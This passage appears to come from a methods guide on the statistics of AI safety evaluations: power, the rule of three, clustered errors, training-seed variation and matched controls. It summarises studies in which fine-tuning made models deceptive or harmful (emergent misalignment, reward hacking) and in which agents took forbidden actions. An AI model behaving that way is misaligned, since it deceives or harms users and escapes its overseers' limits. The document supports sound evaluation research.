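The assumed true effect has to come from outside the data. If the team uses the 15-point difference it observed, the formula gives 36% or 37% power, but this adds no information beyond the p-value. If the team had observed a significant 24-point difference by luck, the same calculation would have made the study look well designed. Anthropic's fine-tuning on examples of ethical conduct, described earlier, lowered the average misalignment rate by 7 points. If the team expected a similar fall, from 30% to 23%, it would need about 620 prompts per arm and would have only 11% power with 40. Published effects are also likely to be too large, for the reason just given, so it would be sensible to try smaller values as well.

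Statisticians disagree about how useful these measures are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (M is for magnitude), by the psychologist Lakens and colleagues, recommends reporting the critical effect size instead (the smallest estimate that would be significant) and testing against a minimum effect of interest rather than zero. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, adds that Type S errors make little conceptual sense because the calculation excludes the possibility that the true effect is exactly zero. He wrote this after Gelman called the measures rhetorical and said he would not typically use them himself. Gelman replied on the same page that he seldom selects results by significance in his own work, but still recommends the measures to people who do.

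Both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates, but they disagree about how to describe the problem. The critical effect size is easier for a small team to report because it doesn't require guessing the true effect. In the example it is 18 points, which lets readers see that an estimate close to 10 could not have been significant. The exaggeration ratio is more useful when there is good outside evidence about the likely effect.

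### Rare failures

The number of prompts needed rises steeply as failures become rarer. Detecting that an intervention halves the failure rate takes 121 prompts per arm if the untrained model fails on 30% of prompts, 435 if it fails on 10%, and about 4,670 if it fails on 1%. If the intervention cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, more than half of all tests with 40 prompts per arm would have no failures in either arm.

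Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the statistical power of eight public safety suites. She assumed that the less safe model gives harmful responses 1% of the time and the safer one 0.5% of the time. The power to detect this difference ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench, two widely cited collections of harmful requests. Reaching 80% power would require about 3,679 prompts per arm.

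This paper is a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company, but its main figure is easy to check. The two variances, 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.005 × 0.995, add up to 0.014875. Kaur used a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. The shortcut formula then gives (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.014875 / 0.005², or 3,679 prompts. The same formula puts the power of the smallest and largest suites at 16% and 59%, close to her simulated values. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts but is usually the better choice for safety, because a one-sided test cannot show that an intervention made the model worse.

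Kaur didn't run any models for these figures. She distinguished the suites only by their number of prompts, so the results don't rank them by quality. Some of the suites aren't designed to measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Her conclusion also depends on the assumed harm rate. At 8%, half of the suites were large enough to detect a halving of that rate.

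### Bounding a rate

A suite that is too small to detect a difference between two models may still be large enough to show that one model's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose a model passes all n prompts. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

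For 40 prompts without a failure, the rule gives 7.5%, and solving the equation exactly gives 7.2%. (The Clopper–Pearson limit of 8.8% given earlier is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end.) A perfect score on 40 prompts is therefore compatible with a model that fails on one prompt in 14. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that the bound can also be calculated for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3, and the exact bound is 10.9%.

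Kaur applies the same reasoning to larger suites. A suite needs at least 299 prompts for a model that fails 1% of the time to have less than a 5% chance of passing, and seven of her eight suites are that large. If a model failed none of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate would be 0.57%, which would rule out a rate of 1%. But the same 520 prompts have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting that an intervention has halved a 1% harm rate. Ruling out a harm rate of 0.1% takes almost 3,000 prompts, and a model with that rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time.

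A bound also doesn't show that one model is safer than another. A perfect score on 40 prompts is only 1.2 times as likely from a model with a failure rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%, so it barely distinguishes them. Kaur calculates that a perfect score becomes twice as likely from the safer model at 138 prompts and ten times as likely at 458.

The bound applies only to failures that the test would have caught. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for a drug's harms before reporting none, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Reviewers of an AI evaluation have the same reason to ask how the grader recognises a failure.

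### More power from the same prompts

Writing new scenarios takes a lot of work, so a team may prefer to get more information from those it has. Pairing is the easiest way to do this. The alternatives take more work or change what the evaluation measures.

Sampling several responses to each prompt can lower the minimum detectable effect, but it reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the responses. In Miller's example of 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. How much this helps the team depends on how much its models' responses to the same prompt vary. With one response per prompt, the team's paired minimum detectable effect is about 21 points. If two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the responses, five responses per prompt lower this to 14 points, and adding more can't lower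 it below 12. If one third does, five responses lower it to 18.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured variation between responses in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that a single response agreed with the majority of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time. It recommends at least three responses per prompt for classifying individual prompts as safe or unsafe. In a comparison, however, most of the noise probably comes from the choice of prompts when a model responds this consistently. More responses per prompt would then improve precision only modestly, and they would multiply the cost of running and grading the test.

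Graded scores keep information that a pass-or-fail score discards. If the severity of responses followed a bell curve and training shifted the whole curve, a pass-or-fail score with failure rates like those in the example would need about twice as many prompts as a graded score to detect the shift. Real severity scores often pile up at zero, so the gain may be smaller. A lower average severity also means something different from a lower failure rate, since training could make mild misconduct milder without changing the worst responses. Kaur mentions another option, a stricter grader that also counts borderline responses as harmful. This raises the failure rate and makes changes easier to detect, but the rate then includes less serious conduct. Either way, the team should choose the scoring before it sees the results.

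The team can also replace easy prompts with harder ones. If the untrained model failed half the time and training halved that rate, 58 prompts per arm would be enough. But prompts that both models always fail add as little to the comparison as prompts that both always pass, so a high failure rate alone doesn't make a test informative. Kaur illustrates this with an invented red-teaming campaign, an organised attempt to provoke harmful behaviour. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely when the model is safe. If it succeeds against 85% of safe models, the ratio is only 1.5.

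Harder prompts make the result less representative of ordinary use, and choosing them carelessly can make training appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose the team keeps only the prompts on which the untrained model failed once. Some of those failures were bad luck, so the same model would do better on a second attempt. If its chance of failure were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the original prompts, it would fail on only two thirds of the selected ones the next time. The team has to discard the responses it used for selection and test both models again, or it will credit the training with this improvement. Harder prompts also don't solve the problem of a smaller effect, which will arise if the team adds a control arm with comparable training and that training alone accounts for part of the fall in failures.

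## What counts as an independent observation?

The calculations so far treat the team's 40 prompts as independent observations, but each prompt shares a template with four others. A model that falsifies records in one hospital scenario will probably do so in the next. Several responses to the same prompt are even less independent, and every response in the trained arm comes from a single training run. The number of independent observations depends on what the team wants to claim.

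### Five levels of variation

Results can vary at five levels. An evaluation needs several prompts to support a claim about other prompts, several training runs for a claim about other training runs, and several models for a claim about other models.

| Level | What differs between examples | Claim that needs several examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled response | chance in generating the text | This model usually handles this prompt safely |
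| Test item | details of the prompt | It also handles other prompts from these families safely |
| Scenario family | the template or theme | It also handles new kinds of situation safely |
| Training run | the random seed | The training method makes this base model safer |
| Base model | the model before training | The method also makes other models safer |

Many studies ignore the last level. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) used one recipe to teach models from three companies to reason in Greek, and measured how many tokens (word fragments) each used per question. Alibaba's Qwen used a third as many tokens as its base model, NVIDIA's model used about the same number as its base model, and OpenAI's used 1.6 times as many. Anyone who tested the recipe on only one of these models would have drawn a conclusion that was wrong for the other two.

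Not every level needs replication. If the team's eight families cover every kind of misconduct it cares about, it needs more prompts within them but no new families. But if they are just the eight that somebody thought of, the team has a sample of only eight from the wider range of misconduct it cares about.

### How much a family of prompts is worth

Suppose each prompt's score has variance σ², and the scores of any two prompts in the same family have correlation ρ. The variance of a family's total is the sum of the m individual variances and the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs, or mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the family's average:

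(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the prompts were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the team's 40 prompts provide as much information as about 18 independent ones.

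| Correlation within families | Design effect | Effective sample size of 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 13 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8 |

In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the differences, not between the failures themselves. A family that is equally hard for both models does not raise ρ, because the difficulty cancels out. Training raises ρ when it helps more in some families than in others.

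A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller computed standard errors with and without allowing for groups of related questions, using results from Anthropic models. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, allowing for groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Squaring this gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the ratio was 3.05, so its 9,622 questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10. The correlation therefore has to be estimated from data, and Miller advises running any pilot on whole groups to make this possible.

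Adding prompts to existing families soon helps very little. With eight families and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size can never exceed 8/0.3, or about 27, however many prompts each family has. Forty prompts in 20 families of two would give an effective sample size of about 31. In the earlier calculation, detecting a fall from 30% to 15% took 85 paired prompts. At the same correlation, it takes about 187 prompts in families of five, or 38 families.

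### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error allows for these correlations without requiring an estimate of ρ. For paired results, Miller's formula is

standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ_c (Σ_i (d_ic − d̄))²)

where d_ic is the difference on prompt i in family c. The formula adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them. If a family's prompts all deviate in the same direction, their sum is large and the standard error grows. If they deviate independently, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

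Suppose the team's eight improved prompts come from three families, with three, three and two improvements, and the two worsened prompts come from two other families. The standard error rises from 7.6 points with the ordinary paired calculation to 11.0 points when clustered by family, and the 95% interval becomes 15 ± 22 points.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula was designed for many clusters and the team has eight. The formula measures deviations from the suite's own average, so the estimated variance is on average only 7/8 of the true variance. An estimate from eight numbers is also imprecise. If family averages are roughly normally distributed, the true standard error could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate. Under the same assumption, the nominal 95% interval contains the true effect only 89% of the time, so 11% of ineffective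 interventions would appear to have an effect.

When the families are equally large, the team can simply average the differences within each family and analyse the eight averages with Student's t distribution, which allows for the imprecision of a variance estimated from only eight values. This gives a standard error of 11.8 points, an interval of 15 ± 28 points and a p-value of 0.24. If the team only wants to make a claim about new prompts from the same eight families, it can use the variation within families instead, which gives a standard error of about 6.4 points. Generalising to new families therefore almost doubles the standard error.

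A permutation test by family avoids the normal approximation. If training had no effect, the observed data would be equally likely with the labels "trained" and "untrained" swapped for a whole family. The test therefore works like the earlier one on single prompts, except that it flips the signs of all five differences in a family together. In the example, three families showed no net change, so flipping their signs doesn't affect the average. Flipping the other five gives 32 distinct combinations, and 10 of them produce an average change at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.31. The lowest possible p-value with five families is 2/32, or 0.06. At least six families would have to show a net change for the result to be significant, however many individual prompts changed.

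### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed-effects model, describes several levels of variation at once. For pass-or-fail results, it might be

log-odds of failure = a + u_family + v_item + r_run + T × (b + w_family)

where T is 1 for the trained model and 0 for the untrained one. The terms u, v and r allow some families, prompts and training runs to have more failures than others. The average effect of training is b, and w allows this effect to differ between families. The software estimates how widely each set of terms varies, then pulls extreme values towards the average, most strongly where there is little data. A family in which all five prompts improved would therefore get a more modest estimate than its raw result suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's open-source package HiBayES fits Bayesian models of this kind to evaluation results.

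These models can handle families of different sizes and missing responses, and their variance estimates are useful for planning the next experiment. But the results depend on which terms the analyst includes. An analyst who leaves out w is assuming that training helps equally in every family, and the interval for b will usually be too narrow for a claim about new families.

A hierarchical model also can't make up for missing replication. With eight families, the prior strongly influences the estimate of how much families vary. If only one model was trained, the analysis can't separate r from b, because a lucky seed and an effective method would produce the same data. The software will still print an interval for b, but its width will depend on the prior for the variation between runs.

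### Repeated responses counted as new evidence

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model with no safety training and fine-tuned it on examples of good conduct written from four ethical outlooks, including consequentialism and virtue ethics. They sampled five responses from each trained model to each of 240 harmful requests. They compared the models using χ² tests, which assume that all observations are independent, and entered all 1,200 responses per model as separate observations.

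This made no difference to the main result. The original model gave harmful responses 92.1% of the time, and the twelve fine-tuned models did so between 4.4% and 35.8% of the time. A gap of that size would be significant with 240 records or far fewer. The rate also fell in all twelve separate training runs, although they started from the same base model.

The ranking of the outlooks is less certain. Among models whose safety examples covered only harassment, the consequentialist one had a harm rate of 18.5% and the virtue-ethics one 22.0%. Del Pinal and colleagues describe the consequentialist model as significantly safer than the others. A χ² test gives p ≈ 0.04 if all 1,200 responses per model are counted as independent, but p ≈ 0.4 if only the 240 prompts are. Counting only prompts is too pessimistic, because five responses to a prompt give more information than one. But a correlation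 of only 0.04 between responses to the same prompt would raise the first p-value above 0.05, and such responses are usually much more strongly correlated. A paired analysis could recover some precision, since both models answered the same prompts, but it requires the result for each prompt. The study's confidence intervals are more reliable than its significance tests because they come from resampling whole prompts.

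In their study of AI agents, Cartagena and Teixeira compared the effects of three sets of standing instructions on six models, and 16 of the 18 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing. They acknowledged that counting all three runs of each configuration as independent makes the standard errors too small, so they repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run per configuration. Thirteen of the 16 results remained significant, and the three that did not were the smallest effects.

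Those three results may still be real. Discarding two thirds of the data removes the repetition but also reduces power, so we would expect some true effects to lose significance. Averaging the three runs of each configuration would have removed the repetition without discarding any data.

The remaining observations aren't fully independent either. The 84 configurations per group consist of 42 scenarios, each worded two ways, spread over six domains such as education and employment. Under neutral instructions, the average share of runs without a forbidden action ranged from 20% in education to 56% in employment. Configurations may also have been repeated more often than the stated 252 runs per group suggest. The p-value for one model's rise from 21% to 50% is far too small for groups of 252, but it fits the roughly 756 runs per group in the results table, which also combine three settings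 of the software that monitors or blocks the agents.

### Variation between training runs

Fraser and colleagues compared the five training seeds described earlier and, separately, tested one fine-tuned model five times to see how much its score varied with the sampled responses. In the most extreme case, harm rates ranged from 73% to 82% across the five seeds, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. With 440 prompts, chance in the responses could account for a standard deviation of at most 2 points, or about a quarter of the variance. Most of the rest presumably came from the seed.

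Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than its base model, regardless of seed. The seed did matter for the smaller effect of temperature. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared several training recipes and built five more sets of training data to try to raise accuracy before they checked how much accuracy varied with the random seed. They then retrained one configuration twice, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any difference between recipes that they had been interpreting, so they withdrew five conclusions.

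They describe the variation from training as roughly twice the sampling error, but this compares two different measures of spread, the gap between the best and worst runs and a margin of ±3.4 points. If 3.4 points is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. With only three runs, however, that standard deviation is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

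The variation may not follow a bell curve either. Two of the runs were almost identical, but the third failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. This looks more like an occasional breakdown than steady noise, and a team with only one run can't tell whether that run broke down. Other outcomes hardly changed between runs. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. A team should therefore measure the variation between seeds for its own safety outcome instead of using a figure measured for accuracy.

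Two runs with the same failure rate can also fail on different prompts. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Pairs of models gave the same answer to only 68% of questions on one task with two answer options, but agreed on 98% when sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The particular prompts that a safety intervention "fixed" may therefore reflect one training run rather than the method.

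More prompts can't remove the variation between runs. If each arm has one run and the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the standard error of the difference between the arms can't fall below √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, however many prompts are used. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error, so it can't fall below about 16 points. If the comparison is with an untrained model, only one arm varies, and the limits are 4 points for the standard error and about 11 points for the minimum detectable effect. With 40 prompts, the team's standard error is 11.8 points, still far above these limits, and adding 4 points of seed variation raises it only to √(11.8² + 4²), or 12.5 points.

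The number of runs needed follows from the usual sample-size formula, with runs in place of prompts:

runs per arm = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × standard deviation / effect)²

Kirouane and Petrocheilos set z₁ to 1.96 and z₂ to 1.28, for 90% power. They would have needed about 11 runs per arm to detect their largest difference, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either. With 80% power and a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a fall of 7 points takes six runs per arm. That figure does not allow for noise from prompts or for having to estimate the standard deviation.

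A permutation test on runs shows the minimum more directly. With three runs per arm, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so even if all three safety-trained models beat all three controls, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per arm, it is 2/70, or 0.03.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose two trained arms each have R training runs, and every model answers the same G families of m prompts, K times each. The variance of the difference between the arms is then approximately

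2r²/R + f²/G + q²/(Gm) + 2s²/(RGmK)

Here r is the standard deviation between training runs, f is how much the effect differs between families, q is how much it differs between prompts within a family, and s is the noise in a single response. Extra responses reduce only the last term. Extra prompts in the same families reduce the last two terms, extra families reduce all but the first, and extra runs reduce the first and last. The formula leaves out the tendency of different seeds to fail on different prompts, which would be another reason to add runs.

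The table compares different designs with 400 responses per arm. It assumes r² = 16, f² = 700, q² = 800 and s² = 400, all in squared percentage points. The values are invented, but they give a design effect of about 2.2 for the team's suite.

| Runs per arm | Families × prompts in each | Responses per prompt from each model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 5 | 10 | 11.9 points |
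| 5 | 8 × 5 | 2 | 10.8 points |
| 5 | 16 × 5 | 1 | 7.9 points |
| 1 | 80 × 5 | 1 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 40 × 2 | 1 | 6.0 points |

Sampling each original prompt ten times takes the least work but is the worst use of the budget. Writing 400 prompts helps a great deal, but writing 80 prompts from 40 templates and training five models per arm helps slightly more. A team whose suite has few templates should add new ones first. Once the suite has many templates, the number of training runs becomes the main limit.

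The best number of responses per model also depends on the cost of training. If one training run costs as much as C graded responses, and the suite is already fixed, a given budget yields the lowest variance when each model gives about √(C × s²/r²) responses. With the values above and a run that costs as much as 400 responses, this is 100 responses per model, and any remaining budget is better spent on training another model.

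Extra runs can take little compute when the model is small. Del Pinal and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their fine-tuned models takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and generating the test responses takes five to ten hours. They could have trained each model with five seeds and sampled one response per prompt from each run. That would have produced the same 1,200 responses per condition to grade, and also shown whether the ranking of the ethical outlooks stayed the same across seeds.

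## What should the trained model be compared with?

More prompts, scenario families and training runs make an estimated difference more precise, but they don't show which part of the training caused it. The team's untrained and safety-trained models differ in the safety content of the training and in everything that came with it, such as the weight updates themselves, the chat format and the style of whoever wrote the examples. The conclusions a trained control arm can support depend on which of these it shares with the safety-trained model.

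### Total, non-specific and specific effects

Suppose the team also trains a control model on neutral text, and it fails on 22% of the prompts. The *total effect* of the safety training is the difference between the untrained and the safety-trained model, 30% − 15%, or 15 points. The *non-specific effect* is the part that comes from being trained at all, 30% − 22%, or 8 points. The *specific effect* is what the safety content adds beyond the control, 22% − 15%, or 7 points. In general,

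(untrained − safety-trained) = (untrained − control) + (control − safety-trained)

This equation holds for any control, even a badly chosen one, because the control's failure rate cancels out. The split between the two parts therefore depends on the control. A team that reports a specific effect of 7 points should also name the control, for example "training on neutral dialogues of the same length".

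The non-specific effect can also be negative. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to fulfil harmful requests. If neutral training raised the team's failure rate from 30% to 38%, the total effect would still be 15 points, but the specific effect would be 23 points. Comparing the trained model only with the untrained one would then understate the effect of the safety content.

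The team has to test the two trained models directly against each other. Finding that only the safety-trained model is significantly better than the untrained model doesn't show that the safety content matters. Suppose each model answers a separate set of 121 prompts, and the observed rates are close to 30% for the untrained model, 22% for the control and 15% for the safety-trained model. The safety-trained model then differs significantly from the untrained one (p ≈ 0.005) and the control doesn't (p ≈ 0.16), but the difference between the two trained models isn't significant either (p ≈ 0.16).

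### What each control rules out

The table lists possible controls, roughly from weakest to strictest. Prompting instead of training comes last because it is used to answer a different question from the others.

| Control arm | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | The model already behaved this well | Any effect of training, whatever the content |
| Neutral text with the same number of tokens | Further training of any kind has this effect | Chat format, answer length, the author's style |
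| Neutral text from the same generating pipeline, in the same format | Format, length or the author's style has this effect | The topic and the prompts |
| The same prompts with different answers | Exposure to the topic and prompts has this effect | Any other difference between the answers, such as tone |
| The same topic with opposite content | The topic has this effect whatever conduct the examples show | Whether the good examples helped or the bad ones did harm |
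| The same prompts and answers, paired at random | The vocabulary and the mix of answers have this effect | Whether safety content also works when it is in the wrong place |
| A prompt in place of training | The model only needed to be told | Why the training works, if it does |

Suppose a stronger language model wrote the team's safety examples as dialogues. Training a control model on encyclopaedia articles with the same number of tokens would control for the weight updates, but the safety-trained model would still have been trained on more dialogue, and perhaps more careful writing, than the control model. A better control would use dialogues about cooking or travel, written by the same stronger model under the same instructions about length and format.

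Comparing the trained model with one trained on opposite content produces the largest contrast, but the result is the easiest to misread. If a model trained on dishonest answers fails 45% of the time and one trained on honest answers fails 15% of the time, the direction of the content clearly matters. But the 30-point gap includes the harm done by the dishonest answers, so measuring how much the honest ones helped also requires a neutral arm.

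Random pairing keeps every prompt and answer but shuffles which answer follows which prompt. It is a strict control if the safety examples are supposed to teach the model which response suits which situation, but a poor one if they teach a general attitude, because an answer that praises honesty still conveys that attitude after the wrong question. Mismatched answers may also have the separate effect of teaching the model to ignore what the user asked.

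To test whether a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) could replace training, the team would put the principles behind its safety examples into one and give it to the untrained model. If that model also failed on only 15% of prompts, training would not be necessary for this behaviour. The team might still prefer training, since someone who deploys the model could remove the system prompt. This test also needs a control, such as a neutral system prompt of similar length.

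### Matched controls in a misalignment benchmark

Research on emergent misalignment must likewise show that bad examples, rather than fine-tuning itself, made a model worse. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets of bad conduct, such as insecure code and wrong medical advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. They then measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and discrimination, using test items outside the training data's topic.

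They express each change as a share of the room that the model had left to get worse:

(trained rate − original rate) / (1 − original rate)

A score of 0.229 could therefore mean a rise from 0% to 22.9%, or from 30% to 46%. Across the eight behaviours, models trained on bad answers scored on average 0.229 higher than their controls. The controls hardly changed, averaging −0.023, so the training prompts and fine-tuning itself explain very little of the rise. A model may also give false answers because it knows less, but this is an unlikely explanation here, since the models trained on bad answers lost only 1.4 points on capability tests, while the controls gained 0.1.

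The deception results show why the content of a control matters. Compared with the original models, training on bad answers raised the deception score by 0.429 and training on the control answers lowered it by 0.114, a difference of 0.543. The control answers were good rather than neutral, and they may have made the models more honest. If so, the difference combines the effects of good and bad answers, and a neutral control might have given a figure closer to 0.429.

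One control, Mistral's Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, did change a great deal. It scored 0.275, which is more than the average for models trained on bad answers, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues suggest that part of the shift may come from training on code in general. However, the seven other models trained on the same secure code scored much lower, so this explanation would have to apply mainly to Ministral. The high score could also come from an unusual training run, since each model was trained only once on each dataset. Repeating Ministral's run with a few new seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

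Domingues and colleagues write in one place that each model and its control shared a random seed, and in another that the seeds differed. Contrary to their argument, a shared seed doesn't rule out training randomness as the cause of a difference, because the same seed can happen to give a good result with one dataset and a bad one with another. The average over about a hundred pairs is still convincing because chance effects in single runs largely cancel out, but the result for any one pair is much less certain.

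### Matching the dose

Two datasets can match in prompts and format and still change a model by different amounts. The amount of training, or dose, depends most obviously on the number of tokens the model learns from, the number of update steps, and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. Doses can differ even when the settings are identical. Domingues and colleagues went through each dataset once in batches of about 16,000 tokens, so the model took more steps on datasets with longer answers. Developers also usually train only on the assistant's answers and not on the user's prompts, in which case the answers have to match in length.

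The dose also depends on how surprising the training text is to the model. The training loss measures this in nats, as the average of −ln p over the answer tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A typical token has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%, at a loss of 3 nats, and about 0.25% at 6 nats. With the same number of steps and learning rate, text with a higher starting loss generally moves the weights further.

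An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how a sensible control can miss this. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano on 200 harmless question-and-answer pairs whose answers all involved excrement. He then asked the model eight standard questions 200 times each. It occasionally gave harmful answers, such as encouraging the user to mix household cleaning products, but much more often than the original model did.

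Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, replied that fine-tuning can cause 1–2% misalignment on such questions even when the data is benign. He suggested comparing the model with one trained on similar prompts and ordinary answers. Bostock trained such a model on the same questions with the same settings, and it gave fewer harmful answers. The prompts and the act of fine-tuning therefore could not explain the whole result.

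But the loss had started at about 6 nats for the scatological answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and it ended near 1 for both. By this measure, the model trained on scatological answers had changed about two and a half times as much. Bostock doubted that this accounted for the whole difference, but he questioned whether his control was the right one. He drew a comparison with research on steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The appropriate control there is a random vector of the same magnitude.

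A commenter then rewrote the scatological answers in mystical language and repeated the experiment. The starting loss was even higher, at about 7 nats, but the model was less misaligned than Bostock's. Surprise alone therefore probably doesn't explain the misalignment, although the evidence is only suggestive because there was a single run of each kind. Another commenter noted that insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences had caused emergent misalignment in earlier experiments, whereas secure code and popular preferences had not. The harmless datasets also seemed closer to what the model would normally write, so those experiments may have varied how unusual the answers were as well as how bad they were.

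Safety training can have the opposite problem. Examples of good conduct often resemble what a chat model already writes, so their starting loss may be low, while neutral text from another source may have a higher one. Training then changes the control model more. If further training erodes safety, as Fraser and colleagues found, the control will look worse than it should, and the safety content will seem more effective than it is.

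The team can measure the starting loss of both datasets before any training and choose neutral examples with a similar average. If it can't find any, it can save checkpoints of the control model during training and compare the safety-trained model with each one. If the conclusion is the same at every checkpoint, the mismatch matters less. Two datasets with different starting losses usually can't be matched on both the number of training steps and how far they change the model, so a report should give the tokens, steps, learning rate, and starting and final loss for every trained model, including controls.

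### When training prompts differ from test prompts

The training prompts in the two trained arms should also resemble the test prompts equally closely. Fine-tuned models often learn a behaviour only for contexts that share some feature with the training data. If every safety example begins with the same system prompt and the test omits it, the training may appear to have failed even though the model behaves well whenever the prompt is present.

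Developers use this deliberately in inoculation prompting, where they add a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it afterwards. The model is supposed to learn the trait only as a response to that prompt and keep everything else it learned from the data. But a fixed prompt can make the wanted behaviour depend on it too. When Qwen2.5 models were trained to answer playfully and in French, with the same request for playfulness before every message, they showed less of both traits once the request was removed. Some irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits, partly or completely. With thousands of different wordings of the request, most of the French came back, and playfulness increased only slightly.

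The same thing can happen in tests of emergent misalignment. In experiments with insecure code and with reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), models trained under Qwen's default system prompt were noticeably less misaligned when tested with "You are a helpful assistant" instead. Models with the same prompt in training and testing were more misaligned. These results come from single seeds, and the effect isn't universal. When models learned to write in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant training prompts made both traits carry over better to new conversations.

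An improvement attributed to an inoculation prompt may also have occurred with an unrelated prompt. A suitable control is a model trained with an irrelevant prompt in the same position. For the team's safety training, the control data should contain the same system prompts in the same proportions as the safety data, and the team should test both models with and without those prompts. If the safety-trained model does better only when the prompts are present, the training has worked but won't benefit users whose conversations don't include them.

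### Two gates

A trained model can beat its control without being any better than the original model, for instance if training made the control worse. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) therefore uses two tests. An intervention has to beat the baseline (the "signal gate") and a placebo that has the same form but lacks the relevant content (the "content gate"). If it passes only the signal gate, İşcan attributes the gain to the form.

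İşcan applied this rule to code repair, but the placebos could easily be adapted to safety interventions. The main experiments tested a code model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40 programming tasks that were difficult for it. Each arm had four attempts at each task, and the task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests. One method added information about the model's errors to the prompt. One of its placebos added text with the same layout but no error information, and the other added errors from a different task. The second method trained an adapter on 1,964 examples that linked a task and a failed program to the program's errors. Its placebo was an adapter trained on the same examples, but with the errors reassigned to the wrong tasks. Both adapters trained for 491 steps, with starting losses of 0.54 and 0.49, so they received similar doses of training.

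| Method | Solved with real error information | Solved with placebo | Solved by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 10 of 40 | 12 (no errors), 8 (another task's errors) | 7 |
| Adapter | 8 of 40 | 10 (reassigned errors) | 8 |

The prompt method reached the required lead of three tasks over the baseline, though a lead of that size could easily be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.23). It failed the content gate because the placebo, which contained no error information, solved two more tasks than it did. The adapter failed both gates.

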